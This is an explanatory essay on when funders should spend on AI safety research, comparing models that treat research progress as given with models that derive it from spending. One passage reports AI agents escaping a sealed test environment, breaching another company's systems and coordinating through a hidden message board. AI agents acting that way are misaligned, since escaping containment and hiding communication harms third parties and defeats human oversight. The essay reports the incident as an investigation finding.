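# Should models of AI safety spending treat research progress as a result of the spending?

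## The question of when to spend on AI safety research

AI safety research is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it aims to train models to pursue what their developers intend, some to contain a model when that training has failed, and some to find out what a model can do. AI companies do part of this research with their own staff and computers. Nonprofits and universities do another part, much of it on grants from philanthropists.

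Anyone who funds AI safety research must decide when to spend a limited budget, and nobody knows when AI will match or surpass human experts at most tasks. A foundation can make grants this year, or invest the money and make larger grants later. A laboratory can run safety experiments on its processors today, or use them to earn money and buy more computing power for safety work in two years. A spending schedule is a plan for how much to spend in each period, with the rest saved or invested.

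To choose a spending schedule, the funder needs a forecast of how safety research will progress, and modelers disagree about where that forecast should come from. One approach treats progress as independent of the spending. Another derives it from the spending, so that a different schedule produces different progress. A model can also combine the two, with some progress happening regardless of the spending and some resulting from it.

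### The sums involved

An informal estimate from 2026 puts philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits at about $1.6 billion for the year, growing about 1.6-fold annually. Figures from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy), are consistent with that total. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists expected 2026 sums for each funder that total roughly $1.8 billion, with some double counting where one funder gives through another.

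The growth rate is less certain than the total. Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025 and look set to almost triple in 2026, well above 1.6-fold, though a commitment can pay out over several years. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a strict definition and estimates $0.22 billion for 2025, less than half the sum of the bulletin's rows for that year.

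Far more money may be coming. The informal estimate puts the total ever available for AI safety philanthropy at over $100 billion in present value, which discounts future sums for what money could earn in the meantime. Most of the expected new wealth is shares in AI companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that all seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* cites a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. That sum is for all causes, not just AI safety, and turning it into about $40 billion a year of new giving depends on both companies listing their shares.

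The existing nonprofits are cheap by comparison. The informal estimate puts the cost of funding them until superintelligence at about $7 billion in present value, on the bold assumption that invested money doubles every year. Most of the money therefore has no settled use or spending date.

### Reasons to save and reasons to spend

Investment returns are the most obvious reason to save. In Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the AI forecaster Tom Davidson discuss returns of ten to a hundred times for a donor who takes transformative AI seriously. They make the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems take over the work of improving AI and their capabilities rise very fast. They suggest that AI labour could replace human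 labour by then, so organisations would no longer be held back by difficulty hiring.

The other reason to wait is to learn more. Dickens (2026) observes in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* that donors have better information later, but that the effects of early donations have more time to compound. He is much less hopeful about investment returns. He generally assumes a real return of 5% a year, and in the comments under his post he argues that a few spectacular years for AI funds are, if anything, weak evidence of poor future returns.

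High returns might not help much even if they materialise. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a reply from August 2026, points out that other future donors already hold AI shares. Suppose a donor's $1 billion would make up half of all giving this year. If the donor waits for it to grow tenfold, other holders' AI shares grow tenfold too, and the donor's $10 billion enters a pool of a trillion dollars a year. On this reasoning, the donor's impact depends on their share of total giving, which falls from half to about 1%. The reply recommends that a large donor give 30 to 50% of the present budget before the end of 2029, whereas MacAskill's draft had suggested about 5%.

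A deadline for spending is a reason not to save. Dickens assumes that his money will stop mattering once very capable AI arrives. If he knew the date, he would give an equal amount each year until then. Because he doesn't, he splits the budget among the possible dates. If arrival in five years and arrival in ten are equally likely, he spreads half the budget over five years and the other half over ten. He therefore gives 15% of the original budget in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a full probability distribution and a median of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. The method leaves out investment returns and does not model what the donations buy.

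MacAskill disagrees that the arrival of such AI is a firm deadline for spending the money. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom a reader quotes in the comments on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, finds that position baffling. Mowshowitz argues that by the time the investments have paid off, either the donor will be dead, humanity will have lost, or things will be going well, with abundant funding and the highest-leverage opportunities already gone. Some opportunities also expire before the technology arrives. *We need unhobbled donors* gives the example of elections and of government positions on AI that are still forming in 2026.

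Diminishing returns within a year favour spreading spending evenly across years rather than concentrating it early or late. Any one year has a limited number of good projects, people to hire and grantmakers to check applications, so each extra dollar buys less research than the one before. A common model makes a year's research output proportional to spending raised to a power η (eta), the returns exponent, which is below one. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) sets η at 0.3 for research. At that value, doubling a year's spending yields only 23% more research, since 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Ignoring interest, a budget spread evenly over five years produces about three times as much research as the same budget spent in one.

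The same exponent, 0.3, also greatly reduces the benefit of investment returns. Spending ten times the money within one year buys only twice the research, and spending a hundred times the money buys four times as much. Much of the case for saving therefore depends on MacAskill's claim about AI labour. If hiring stops being the obstacle and the exponent rises towards one, ten times the money buys close to ten times the research. The value of 0.3 is a guess by Cook, who says he spent at least five minutes choosing each number, and sometimes no more than that. His 90% interval for the exponent runs from 0.1 to 0.6.

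Some research also has to happen in sequence. An experiment may depend on the result of the one before it, and a new organisation needs time to work out what to do and to earn trust. Money can shorten these steps only so much. MacAskill worries that growing philanthropy well may depend on real-world learning that no amount of AI labour can speed up, which he says might defeat his whole argument. He also accepts, in a passage the reply quotes, that spending now to prepare for more and better giving later will often look best.

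In Chuzeville's scenario model, which he warns is not a forecast, $6.84 billion is available for AI safety in 2028, 31 times the 2025 level. The field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion of that, or 4.2 times the 2025 level. About $20 billion in unspent funding builds up through 2032, and the field cannot absorb a full year's funding until 2033.

### Research as product and research as information

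Safety research serves two purposes for its funder, and the work of the nonprofit Redwood Research can illustrate both. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025, partly for work on AI control. Control methods are meant to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is working against its operators. The first purpose of research is to provide a product, such as a control method. A control method that works lowers the risk as soon as a company adopts it, whether or not any funder has read the paper.

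In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a sealed-off test environment and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They reported, among other things, that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. This finding doesn't make any model safer by itself, but it gives a funder who reads it a reason to spend more on monitoring communication between agents. Research as information is research that helps a funder decide what to fund, how much to spend or when to spend it.

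Research that serves as a product has to be ready before the danger it guards against, but research that serves as information has to arrive before the decision it could change, which may be years earlier. Information is of very little use to a funder who has already spent everything.

### Exogenous and endogenous progress

Economists call a quantity exogenous if it comes from outside a model and endogenous if the model produces it. Exogenous research progress happens whatever the decision-maker spends. Endogenous progress depends on how much the decision-maker spends and when. Let R stand for the research stock, a single number for the useful safety knowledge accumulated so far, and let x be spending per year. The exogenous assumption is

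R = R(t),

a function of time alone. The endogenous assumption describes the growth of the stock instead:

dR/dt = f(x, R).

The growth of R depends on spending, x, and on R itself, because earlier results can make later ones cheaper or more expensive. New findings may open several lines of work that people can pursue in parallel, or they may make further progress depend on solving a few hard problems. In Cook and Corlouer's version, the growth of R is x^η · R^α plus a term for the ageing of old results. A positive α means that research gets cheaper as knowledge accumulates, and a negative α means that it gets more expensive.

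Both roles of research can be exogenous or endogenous, which gives four cases.

| | Exogenous | Endogenous |
|---|---|---|
| **Research as product** | Safety methods from university groups that the funder does not support | Control methods that Redwood develops on Coefficient's grant |
| **Research as information** | Each year that passes without very capable AI, which shifts everyone's estimate of the arrival date | The results of the funder's own past grants, which show what is worth funding next |

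The lower row matters for the claim that later donors know more. Dickens means knowledge that comes with time, which a funder gains just by waiting. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* stresses the "information and practice" that come from making grants and looking back at how they turned out, which a funder who only waits does not gain. The dispute over how much of the useful knowledge is of each kind is separate from the one over how strongly the product responds to money, so a model can be right about one and wrong about the other.

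Whether research progress can be treated as exogenous also depends on the funder. Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, expects to give about $6 million in 2026, so it can treat nearly all safety research as exogenous. Coefficient Giving cannot, because it provides more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Cook and Corlouer model a more extreme case, in which one funder controls all the community's money for reducing AI risk. They leave out research produced outside the community, such as work in universities, and say this is probably their model's biggest weakness.

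### Why the plan and the forecast depend on each other

If progress is exogenous, the funder can first forecast R and then choose the best schedule given that forecast. If progress is endogenous, the funder still needs a forecast of R to choose the schedule, but the forecast depends on which schedule is chosen.

A funder might pay for an entire field at $100 million a year, and a forecaster might extend the trend to predict ten units of new research over the next decade. The funder concludes from the forecast that the field is in good shape, cuts spending to $10 million a year and invests the rest. If the returns exponent is 0.3 and the existing stock of research doesn't affect the cost of new research, progress falls to half its former pace, and the field produces five units over the decade. The forecast was sound when it was made, but the funder made it false by acting on it. After a new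 forecast of five units, the funder might raise spending again, which would put that forecast out of date as well. The funder needs a spending schedule that is best given the forecast and a forecast that is correct given the schedule.

How badly the simple order fails depends on the exponent. At 0.1, the low end of Cook's interval, the same 90% cut would slow research by only about a fifth, and a funder who ignored the problem would make only a small error. At 0.6, the cut would slow research by three quarters.

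The effect of a funder's spending on research progress also depends on the funder's size. Assuming total spending of $1.6 billion in 2026, an exponent of 0.3 on that total, and no other donor stepping in, research would slow by about 0.1% if Manifund stopped giving and by about 25% if Coefficient Giving did.

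## The case for taking research progress as given

### Small funders

Suppose a funder supplies 1% of all spending on AI safety research and the returns exponent is 0.3. If the funder withdraws and nobody replaces the money, the field's output falls to 0.99^0.3, or 99.7%, of its former level. Even if output were proportional to spending (an exponent of 1), the loss would be only 1%, far smaller than the likely error in any forecast of safety research. The funder can therefore forecast progress without modeling the effect of its own grants.

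A funder in this position resembles a farmer who cannot affect the price of wheat and only has to decide when to sell. Let X(t) be the whole field's spending in year t, A(t) the productivity of research that year, and r the yearly return on investments. The field's output is A(t)·X(t)^η, so an extra dollar adds η·A(t)·X(t)^(η−1). A dollar invested until year t has become (1 + r)^t dollars, and the research they buy is

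V(t) = (1 + r)^t · η · A(t) · X(t)^(η−1).

The funder controls nothing on the right-hand side. If research is equally useful whenever it happens, the best plan is to give everything in the year when V is highest. A large funder can't plan this way, because its own money would raise X in the chosen year and lower V.

The formula doesn't automatically favour waiting. If the field's spending grows 1.6-fold a year, as AI safety philanthropy recently has, then at an exponent of 0.3 an extra dollar buys 28% less research each year than the year before. To make up for that, savings have to grow by 39% a year, or by less if research productivity also rises. At the 5% real return Dickens assumes, productivity would have to rise by 32% a year.

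Harris's *Summary* describes an earlier working paper in which MacAskill listed what matters most in choosing when to donate. The list includes how quickly other people are funding the best opportunities and how donors' ability to identify opportunities will change. A small donor can only forecast these things. Other people's funding enters the formula through X, and better identification of opportunities raises A.

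### Knowledge that arrives without the funder

The most developed estimate of how much a donor gains from other people's learning is in *Investing to Give* (Hoeijmakers, 2020), a study for Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists. Its fictional donor, Mary, has $1 million and wants the highest expected long-term impact. She can give the money away now, or put it in a fund that holds stock-market index funds for ten years and then gives to the best opportunity it can find.

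Mary can produce endogenous learning by paying for research that compares causes, or for a trial of a new kind of project. Exogenous learning includes scientific advances, moral progress and the results of projects that other donors try. It also includes knowledge that takes time, because an experiment has to finish or there aren't yet enough trained people in a field.

The model multiplies three factors to compare giving in ten years with giving today:

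impact ratio = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness.

Persistence is the extent to which the money still reaches high-impact projects after ten years, given the risk that the fund's values drift or someone else takes control of it. The last factor compares the best opportunities that Founders Pledge can find ten years from now with the best it can find today.

On average, Mary has nine times as much impact by investing as by giving now. Investing has a 70% chance of doing better, and the 90% credible interval for the ratio runs from 0.1 to almost 40. Investing wins in most cases because index funds typically double in nominal value over a decade, but a doubling alone can't produce a ninefold average. The remaining factor of more than four has to come from better giving opportunities, an improvement Hoeijmakers attributes largely to exogenous learning.

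Most of the experts surveyed for the study expected exogenous learning to raise cost-effectiveness more than any other force over the decade. They thought it very likely to outweigh the forces that would lower cost-effectiveness, such as growth in the number of impact-focused funders. Many saw a meaningful chance that learning would make the best opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective.

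The study calls the change in cost-effectiveness both the most important and the most uncertain argument for investing. The experts did not all agree, and the survey's method and sample had important limitations. Research on long-term impact was also very new in 2020, so it had a lot of room to improve but little history for estimating how fast it would.

The same calculation for two other aims gives lower ratios:

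| Donor's aim | Average impact of investing for ten years, relative to giving now | Probability that investing does better |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term impact | 9 | 70% |
| Averting animal suffering | 4.2 | 60% |
| Benefiting people alive today | 2.1 | 50% |

Hoeijmakers thinks slower exogenous learning probably explains the low figure for people alive today. Development economists have studied that area for decades, so a donor who waits has less left to learn. If this is right, waiting helps most in young fields and helps less as they mature.

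AI safety was a young field in 2020, but its funding has since grown quickly. Coefficient's commitments alone are on track to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. If the whole field's spending rose as fast, and research grew with spending at an exponent of 0.3, an extra dollar would buy only 29% as much research as before. Learning would have to make each grant about 3.5 times as effective to offset this. The study called a fall in cost-effectiveness "somewhat plausible" for the same reason.

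The ninefold figure also leaves out what Hoeijmakers calls investment-like giving, or grants meant mainly to make more money or people available for the best opportunities later. Training safety researchers can be an example. Such grants could match or beat financial returns, because the people they bring in also benefit from whatever the world learns in the meantime. Two commenters on the study thought this was the most important open question, and one leaned towards giving now because of it.

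Mary's result applies to an individual donor with a modest budget. If the budget is above about $100 million, the donor's timing starts to affect how much high-impact giving happens worldwide in a given year, and the advice becomes less reliable.

### Saving to buy AI labour

AI companies improve their models whatever safety funders do, so if the models become good enough to do safety research, A(t) rises sharply without those funders' help. A donor who has saved money can then pay for the models to do research, or for the computing power to run them. In the Forethought episode, MacAskill and Davidson discuss directing such AI researchers towards biodefence, information security and AI interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). They also expect a period when donors can get unusually good value for their money if they adapt to cheap intellectual work faster than large institutions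 do.

The informal estimate of AI safety funding also contains a tentative case for spending most of the money on computing power during the intelligence explosion, because existing nonprofits can use only a small part of it. Computing power for AI labour, experiments and training could absorb tens of billions of dollars in present value.

The writer's own figures, however, favor giving to existing nonprofits over saving for computing power. An extra $1 billion for the nonprofits is worth as much as cutting the probability of an AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points. The same sum saved for computing power is worth 0.04 points if it grows at the average rate for the community's investments, and perhaps 0.1 points if the donor invests better. The writer calls the computing figures very unstable and thinks the community is spending too little now. So the estimate supports saving money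 that the nonprofits can't use well, but not cutting their grants.

The writer admits that little work exists on this plan, and that donors may be unable to buy computing power or use it well. Price is one possible obstacle. If a single high-end, H100-class chip could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, about 15 times the rental price when a commentator made the calculation in 2026. At that price, a donor whose investments had grown tenfold could rent a third fewer chips than the original sum would have rented in 2026, although each chip would do far more useful work.

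Buying the chips early would protect a donor against that rise. *Just Compute* proposes a nonprofit that would buy chips, run a data centre and grant computing time to AI researchers. A commenter asked why researchers would want this instead of dollars, which they could spend with any cloud provider or on something else. One answer is that future chip time may be underpriced today. If AI soon automates valuable research, an hour on a chip will become much more valuable, while an ordinary computing credit will still be worth the same number of dollars. But a nonprofit that owns chips has to house and power them, and the chips become outdated.

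The investment returns are also in dispute. The informal estimate assumes that a donor who invests very skilfully, aggressively and tax-free could multiply their share of world wealth 400-fold before superintelligence. One commenter replied that funds with the best recent returns could not repeat them with hundreds of billions of dollars. Borrowing to invest would also risk losing everything if events differed only slightly from what the donor expected.

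*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* objects that the plan to wait until AI is much more capable, then give it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, sounds like letting AI take over. It also points out that AI can already do many tasks, so if productivity rises gradually, donors can buy AI labour now and keep buying it as it improves, instead of saving for one moment.

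MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. This is probably because a small donor can spend all their money on good projects this year, while a very large one runs out of good projects and has to save the rest anyway. The weaker case for small donors is a problem for the exogenous view, because they are the donors who can most safely take progress as given.

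### Simpler forecasts

A forecaster who treats progress as a function of time needs only a trend, and can check it against the next year's results. Deriving progress from spending requires the returns exponent, an estimate of how existing knowledge affects the cost of new research, an estimate of how fast old results lose value, and a prediction of what other funders will do. Cook had to guess such numbers for his model.

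A complicated model also leaves more room for mistakes. A reader who examined Cook and Corlouer's model in detail reported errors large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. For example, the model compares spending before and after a "fire alarm", an event that makes the danger from AI widely apparent. The result of this comparison seemed to depend on the unit of money used, which should make no difference. The reader still recommended the model as a starting point for calculating a spending schedule.

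Past data may not settle which kind of model is right. Suppose spending grows 1.6-fold a year and research output grows by 30% a year. An exponent of 0.3 on spending, together with a 13% yearly rise in productivity, fits these figures, and so does an exponent of 0.56 with no rise in productivity. A plain trend of 30% growth fits equally well and needs only one number.

All three give the same forecast as long as spending keeps growing as it has. If spending stopped growing, the first would predict growth of 13% a year, the second no growth, and the plain trend 30%. Manifund can't change the course of the field's spending, so it can use the trend. Coefficient and the donors who expect to sell AI shares can change it, so that reason for using the trend doesn't apply to them.

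### Free-riding between funders

A small funder can leave the 0.3% out of its forecast, but that 0.3% is everything its money buys. A funder that takes research as given in the strict sense believes its own grants change nothing, so it has no reason to make them. If every funder reasoned this way, nobody would pay for the research, and the progress they all assumed would not happen.

In a field with a hundred funders who each supply 1% of the money, each funder can correctly calculate that its own withdrawal would reduce output by 0.3%. If fifty withdraw, output falls by 19%, more than the 15% that their separate calculations add up to, because each calculation is correct only if the other ninety-nine funders stay. If ninety withdraw, output falls by half, and if all of them do, it falls to nothing.

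This can easily happen when many people face the same choice at once. An individual Anthropic employee may be a small donor, but the informal estimate's guess is that the staff together own about 24% of the company and have pledged around 65% of that to charity. If the same argument for waiting convinces all of them, their combined delay will affect the field.

Exogenous learning has the same weakness. Mary's exogenous learning includes the research that Founders Pledge does during her ten years of waiting, and she can wait for that research only because other donors pay for it in the meantime. How much of a funder's learning depends on spending is a separate dispute.

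A more careful funder takes only the other funders' spending as given and counts the research that its own money adds. This removes the extreme result but can still leave research short of money. Published safety research is a public good, meaning that everyone can benefit from it, including those who did not pay. A funder that counts only its own benefit will therefore free-ride, spending too little and hoping that others will cover the rest.

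The shortfall can be large. Suppose ten AI companies benefit equally from the same research, and each spends until its last dollar brings it one dollar of benefit. Acting together, they would spend until the last dollar brought them a combined benefit of one dollar. If research is proportional to total spending raised to the power η, their total spending when acting separately is 10^(−1/(1−η)) of what it would be if they acted together. When η is 0.3, they spend less than 4% as much and get 37% as much research.

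Nobody knows how valuable safety research will prove, and a funder can't take a grant back. *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty* (2013) models contributions with both features. Voluntary giving again falls short of what a central planner would choose. In an exactly solved example with identical contributors, uncertainty and irreversibility do not change the degree of free-riding, though one might expect them to make it worse.

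Funders can also influence one another. *A Group Public Goods Game with Position Uncertainty* (2022) studies groups that contribute one after another. The groups don't know exactly where they are in the sequence, but they see what some of the groups just before them gave. In one version, everybody may contribute if the return on the public good is high enough. Visible contributions can then lead others to contribute, so a funder's effect on the field may exceed its share of the spending.

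Unlike companies, philanthropists who all want the same outcome each count the whole benefit to the world, so none gains by leaving the others to pay. They may still free-ride if they also care about different causes. For example, a donor who values both AI safety and animal welfare may leave AI safety to Coefficient and give everything to animals. Donors can also agree entirely about the cause but disagree about when to fund it.

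### Patient and impatient funders

Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies that last kind of disagreement. The funders in his model pay for one public good, and the benefit at each moment depends on their total spending. Each funder has a fixed budget and decides only when to spend it, investing what it hasn't yet spent. The funders differ in their discount rates, the yearly rates at which they mark down future benefits. Patient funders have lower rates than impatient ones.

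A funder who gives in two different years must value the last dollar equally in both, since otherwise it would do better to move money between them. If the benefit of total spending X is X^η, this condition means that X has to grow at the rate

g = (r − δ)/(1 − η),

where r is the return on investments and δ the funder's discount rate. Let the return be 5% and the exponent 0.3. A funder with a discount rate of 10% wants total spending to fall by about 7% a year, and one with a rate of 2% wants it to rise by about 4% a year. Total spending can't do both. At any given time, therefore, at least one of them prefers to move its money to another date.

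In the simplest versions of the model, the impatient funder pays for everything at first while the patient one only invests, and later the patient one pays for everything. This gives the impatient funder what Trammell calls a "first-mover advantage", because it can spend its budget early and the patient funder will still pay for the later years. Even a slight difference in discount rates produces this outcome.

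Forecasters therefore cannot simply take another funder's spending as given. Trammell (2020) argues in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* that a philanthropist who shares a cause with others must consider how his own spending schedule changes theirs. The size of the change depends partly on the other donors' motives. Donors who care only about their own giving, a motive economists call warm glow, keep to their plans whatever anyone else does, while donors who care about the total adjust.

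If a large funder fully adjusts for a small donor's timing, that timing doesn't affect how much the field spends each year. Suppose the small donor gives $1 million this year instead of next, and the large funder responds by moving $1 million of its own spending from this year to next. Spending in each year is then the same as if the small donor had waited. The small donor still adds $1 million to the field's total spending.

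The model also gives the strongest case for a small patient funder to wait. As the patient funder's share of the initial money falls towards zero, its payoff from acting patiently, relative to acting on a higher discount rate, typically grows without limit. Trammell considers whether patient philanthropists should in some circumstances invest for centuries before giving.

That conclusion holds only if the money will still matter for a very long time. A constant hazard of money becoming useless has the same effect in the formula as a higher discount rate. A hazard of 10% a year gives a median of about seven years, the figure Dickens uses for very capable AI, and raises the patient funder's effective discount rate from 2% to 12%. If that funder were alone, it would want spending to fall by 10% a year and would spend about 15% of its remaining money each year, instead of less than 1%.

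### Giving before the new donors arrive

Trammell's patient funder saves because other funders spend earlier than it would like and leave too little money for the distant future. In AI safety, money may instead be short now. One donor argued this in December 2025, when Anthropic was reportedly considering going public at a valuation of about $300 billion. Many of its employees hold views on charity similar to his, and he expected them to have billions of dollars to give once they could sell their shares.

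In his example, other donors give $1 million to a charity this year and $10 million next year. He has $200,000, and can give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's total by 9% but next year's by only 1%. At an exponent of 0.3, that $100,000 buys about 4.6 times as much research this year as next year, so waiting would do as well only if he could invest the money and grow it 4.6-fold in a year. He also argued that programmes take time to expand, and that early money helps organisations prepare to use the later money.

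He treated other donors' giving as fixed, as a small funder should, and concluded that he should give more now. On the exogenous view, a small donor should give in the years when money will be scarcest relative to good opportunities, so a donor who holds this view need not save.

The argument depends on the forecast of other people's giving. The donor said this forecast could fail if Anthropic collapsed, the listing took years, or the employees preferred other causes. A reader added that people who become rich often rationalise keeping money they once meant to give away.

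Another reader objected that large funders such as Coefficient could also see the new money coming, and should already have moved grants from well-funded years to poorly funded ones until an extra dollar did equal good in each. The reader would therefore have been surprised by a large fall in the value of an extra dollar between 2025 and 2026. But Coefficient's commitments were on track to almost triple between those years. If total spending in the field grew as fast, an extra dollar would buy only about half as much research in 2026 as in 2025, assuming an exponent of 0.3 and no improvement in the funding opportunities.

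The future donors could not even out spending across the years themselves, because most of their wealth was in shares they were not free to sell. Anthropic later arranged a staff share sale with $6 billion from buyers, so some could give sooner. The informal estimate was that the company would list around December 2026 and that shareholders would very likely be able to sell by June 2027. The OpenAI Foundation also holds shares, worth $180 billion according to The Counterfactual.

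New donors may not be ready to give as soon as they can sell their assets. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that new funders may not be able to distribute money effectively before the critical period, and that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. If the new donors need a year or two to hire staff and find projects, existing donors' money will stay scarce for that much longer.

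## The case for deriving research progress from spending

A small donor can plan around a forecast of safety research because the donor's own grants barely change it. If everyone who pays for the research pooled their money in a single fund, its managers would have no research funded by others to forecast. They would have to estimate what each possible budget would buy, and then choose one. Coefficient Giving is closer to this position than a small donor is.

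### How much to spend, leaving out when

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the economics of safety regulation to AI. He asks what share of its income a whole society should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. A representative person has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If δ(x) is the probability of extinction, the person chooses x to maximise

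u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V,

where u is the benefit from consumption, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts the future. At the best x, a dollar of extra consumption is worth exactly as much as the safety it could have bought:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, s, that should go to safety:

s/(1 − s) = responsiveness of the risk × size of the risk × value of remaining life.

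Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. He starts with cautious figures of 0.01 for responsiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 years of consumption for the value of remaining life. The last figure is $10 million, a value of life that US agencies commonly use, divided by annual consumption of $56,000 per person. Multiplying the three figures shows that even these cautious inputs justify spending 1.8% of national income.

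The full calculation needs a formula for what spending achieves. Jones uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−kx),

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove, and k sets how fast spending removes it. In his baseline the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending one full year's GDP would halve the removable part, and a second year's GDP would halve what was left. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

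| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the draws. One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 180 times what philanthropists are giving to AI safety nonprofits in 2026.

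In a third of the random draws, however, the best amount to spend was zero. In these draws, the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the paper (an OOM is a factor of ten), asked what Jones had assumed about how much each dollar reduces risk. Jones had no measurement of this, and in the draws, the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from 0 to 99%. If that fraction were 10% and the other inputs stayed at their baseline values, the best amount to spend would be zero.

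In Jones's model, the risk depends only on total spending over the period, so a dollar spent in the first year does as much good as a dollar spent in the tenth. The model also assumes that unspent money earns no return and that the danger never comes early. The length of the period affects only the optimal total, which is about 0.8 years' worth of GDP if the danger is five years away and 2 years' worth if it is twenty years away. The model therefore supports a large budget but doesn't show when to spend it.

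### An unknown amount of research by an unknown date

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) also models the timing of safety spending and of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Philanthropists start with a fixed sum. Once a decade, they choose how much to spend on safety research and invest the rest for a return. Making AGI safe takes a certain total amount of research spending, but nobody knows how much. If the philanthropists have spent that much by the time AGI arrives, AGI is safe; otherwise, everyone dies.

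The research stock R in this model is simply all the money spent so far. Let p be the probability that AGI arrives in a given decade, F(R) the probability that R is enough, and M the money left over. The philanthropists maximise the sum over all decades of

p · F(R) · log(M).

The arrival date and the required spending both follow log-normal distributions, so each is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it, and could plausibly differ from it by a factor of ten. Saving increases both the research the money can eventually buy and the sum left over at the end, but the research may come too late.

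| Median arrival of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| About 2050 | A peak of 3% of capital a year, within a few decades of the median date |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not arrived |

Dickens wanted to test whether shorter timelines call for faster spending, and they do. The spending rates are less reliable. He used ten-year steps because his software could not handle a separate choice for each year over two centuries. With a ten-year median, there is a 50% chance that the arrival date falls within the first step, and the model treats money spent in the first year the same as money spent in the ninth.

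He also assumed that philanthropists can turn any amount of money into research instantly, which in effect sets the returns exponent to one. In an earlier draft of the model, which only minimised the chance of extinction, the resulting plan was sometimes to spend a little each decade and then the whole remaining budget at once, usually in or just before the most dangerous decade. With an exponent of 0.3, this would be very wasteful, because ten years' money spent in a single year buys only a fifth as much research as the same money spread evenly over the ten years.

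The rates in the table are low largely because of the term log(M), which gives value to money left over after AGI arrives. A commenter objected that a future with safe AGI would be enormously valuable however much money the philanthropists had left. Dickens replied that he was unsure what that future would look like, and that he had added the term to make the test harder. Without it, the philanthropists have no other use for their money, so their high spending is unsurprising. The draft without the term recommended much faster spending. A funder who cares only about preventing a catastrophe should therefore not treat 5% a year as an upper limit.

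### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer replace the ten-year steps with continuous time and let the returns to spending diminish. Their funder has money M and spends it on two things. Research is what the funder would need to make AGI go well if it had complete control over the system. Influence is the control it actually has, for instance through personal contacts at AI companies or through legislation. With x for yearly spending on research and z for yearly spending on influence, the three stocks change as follows:

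dM/dt = r · M − x − z

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λ · R

dI/dt = c · z^(η_I) · I^(α_I) + λ_I · I

The funder's money grows at the rate r, minus what the funder spends. Research grows with spending, at a rate that also depends, through α, on how much research already exists, and it loses value with age if λ is negative. Influence follows the same pattern, with its own constants and an extra factor, c, which falls as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers. The writers guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy only 2% as much as in 2015.

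| Input | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent for research, η | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns exponent for influence, η_I | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of existing research on new research, α | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence on new influence, α_I | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Yearly ageing of research, λ | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 |
| Yearly ageing of influence, λ_I | −0.25 | −3 to −0.15 |
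| Starting money | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Growth of money, r | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | 5–40% now, 3–15% later |
| Discount rate, d | 2% a year | 0.5–5% |

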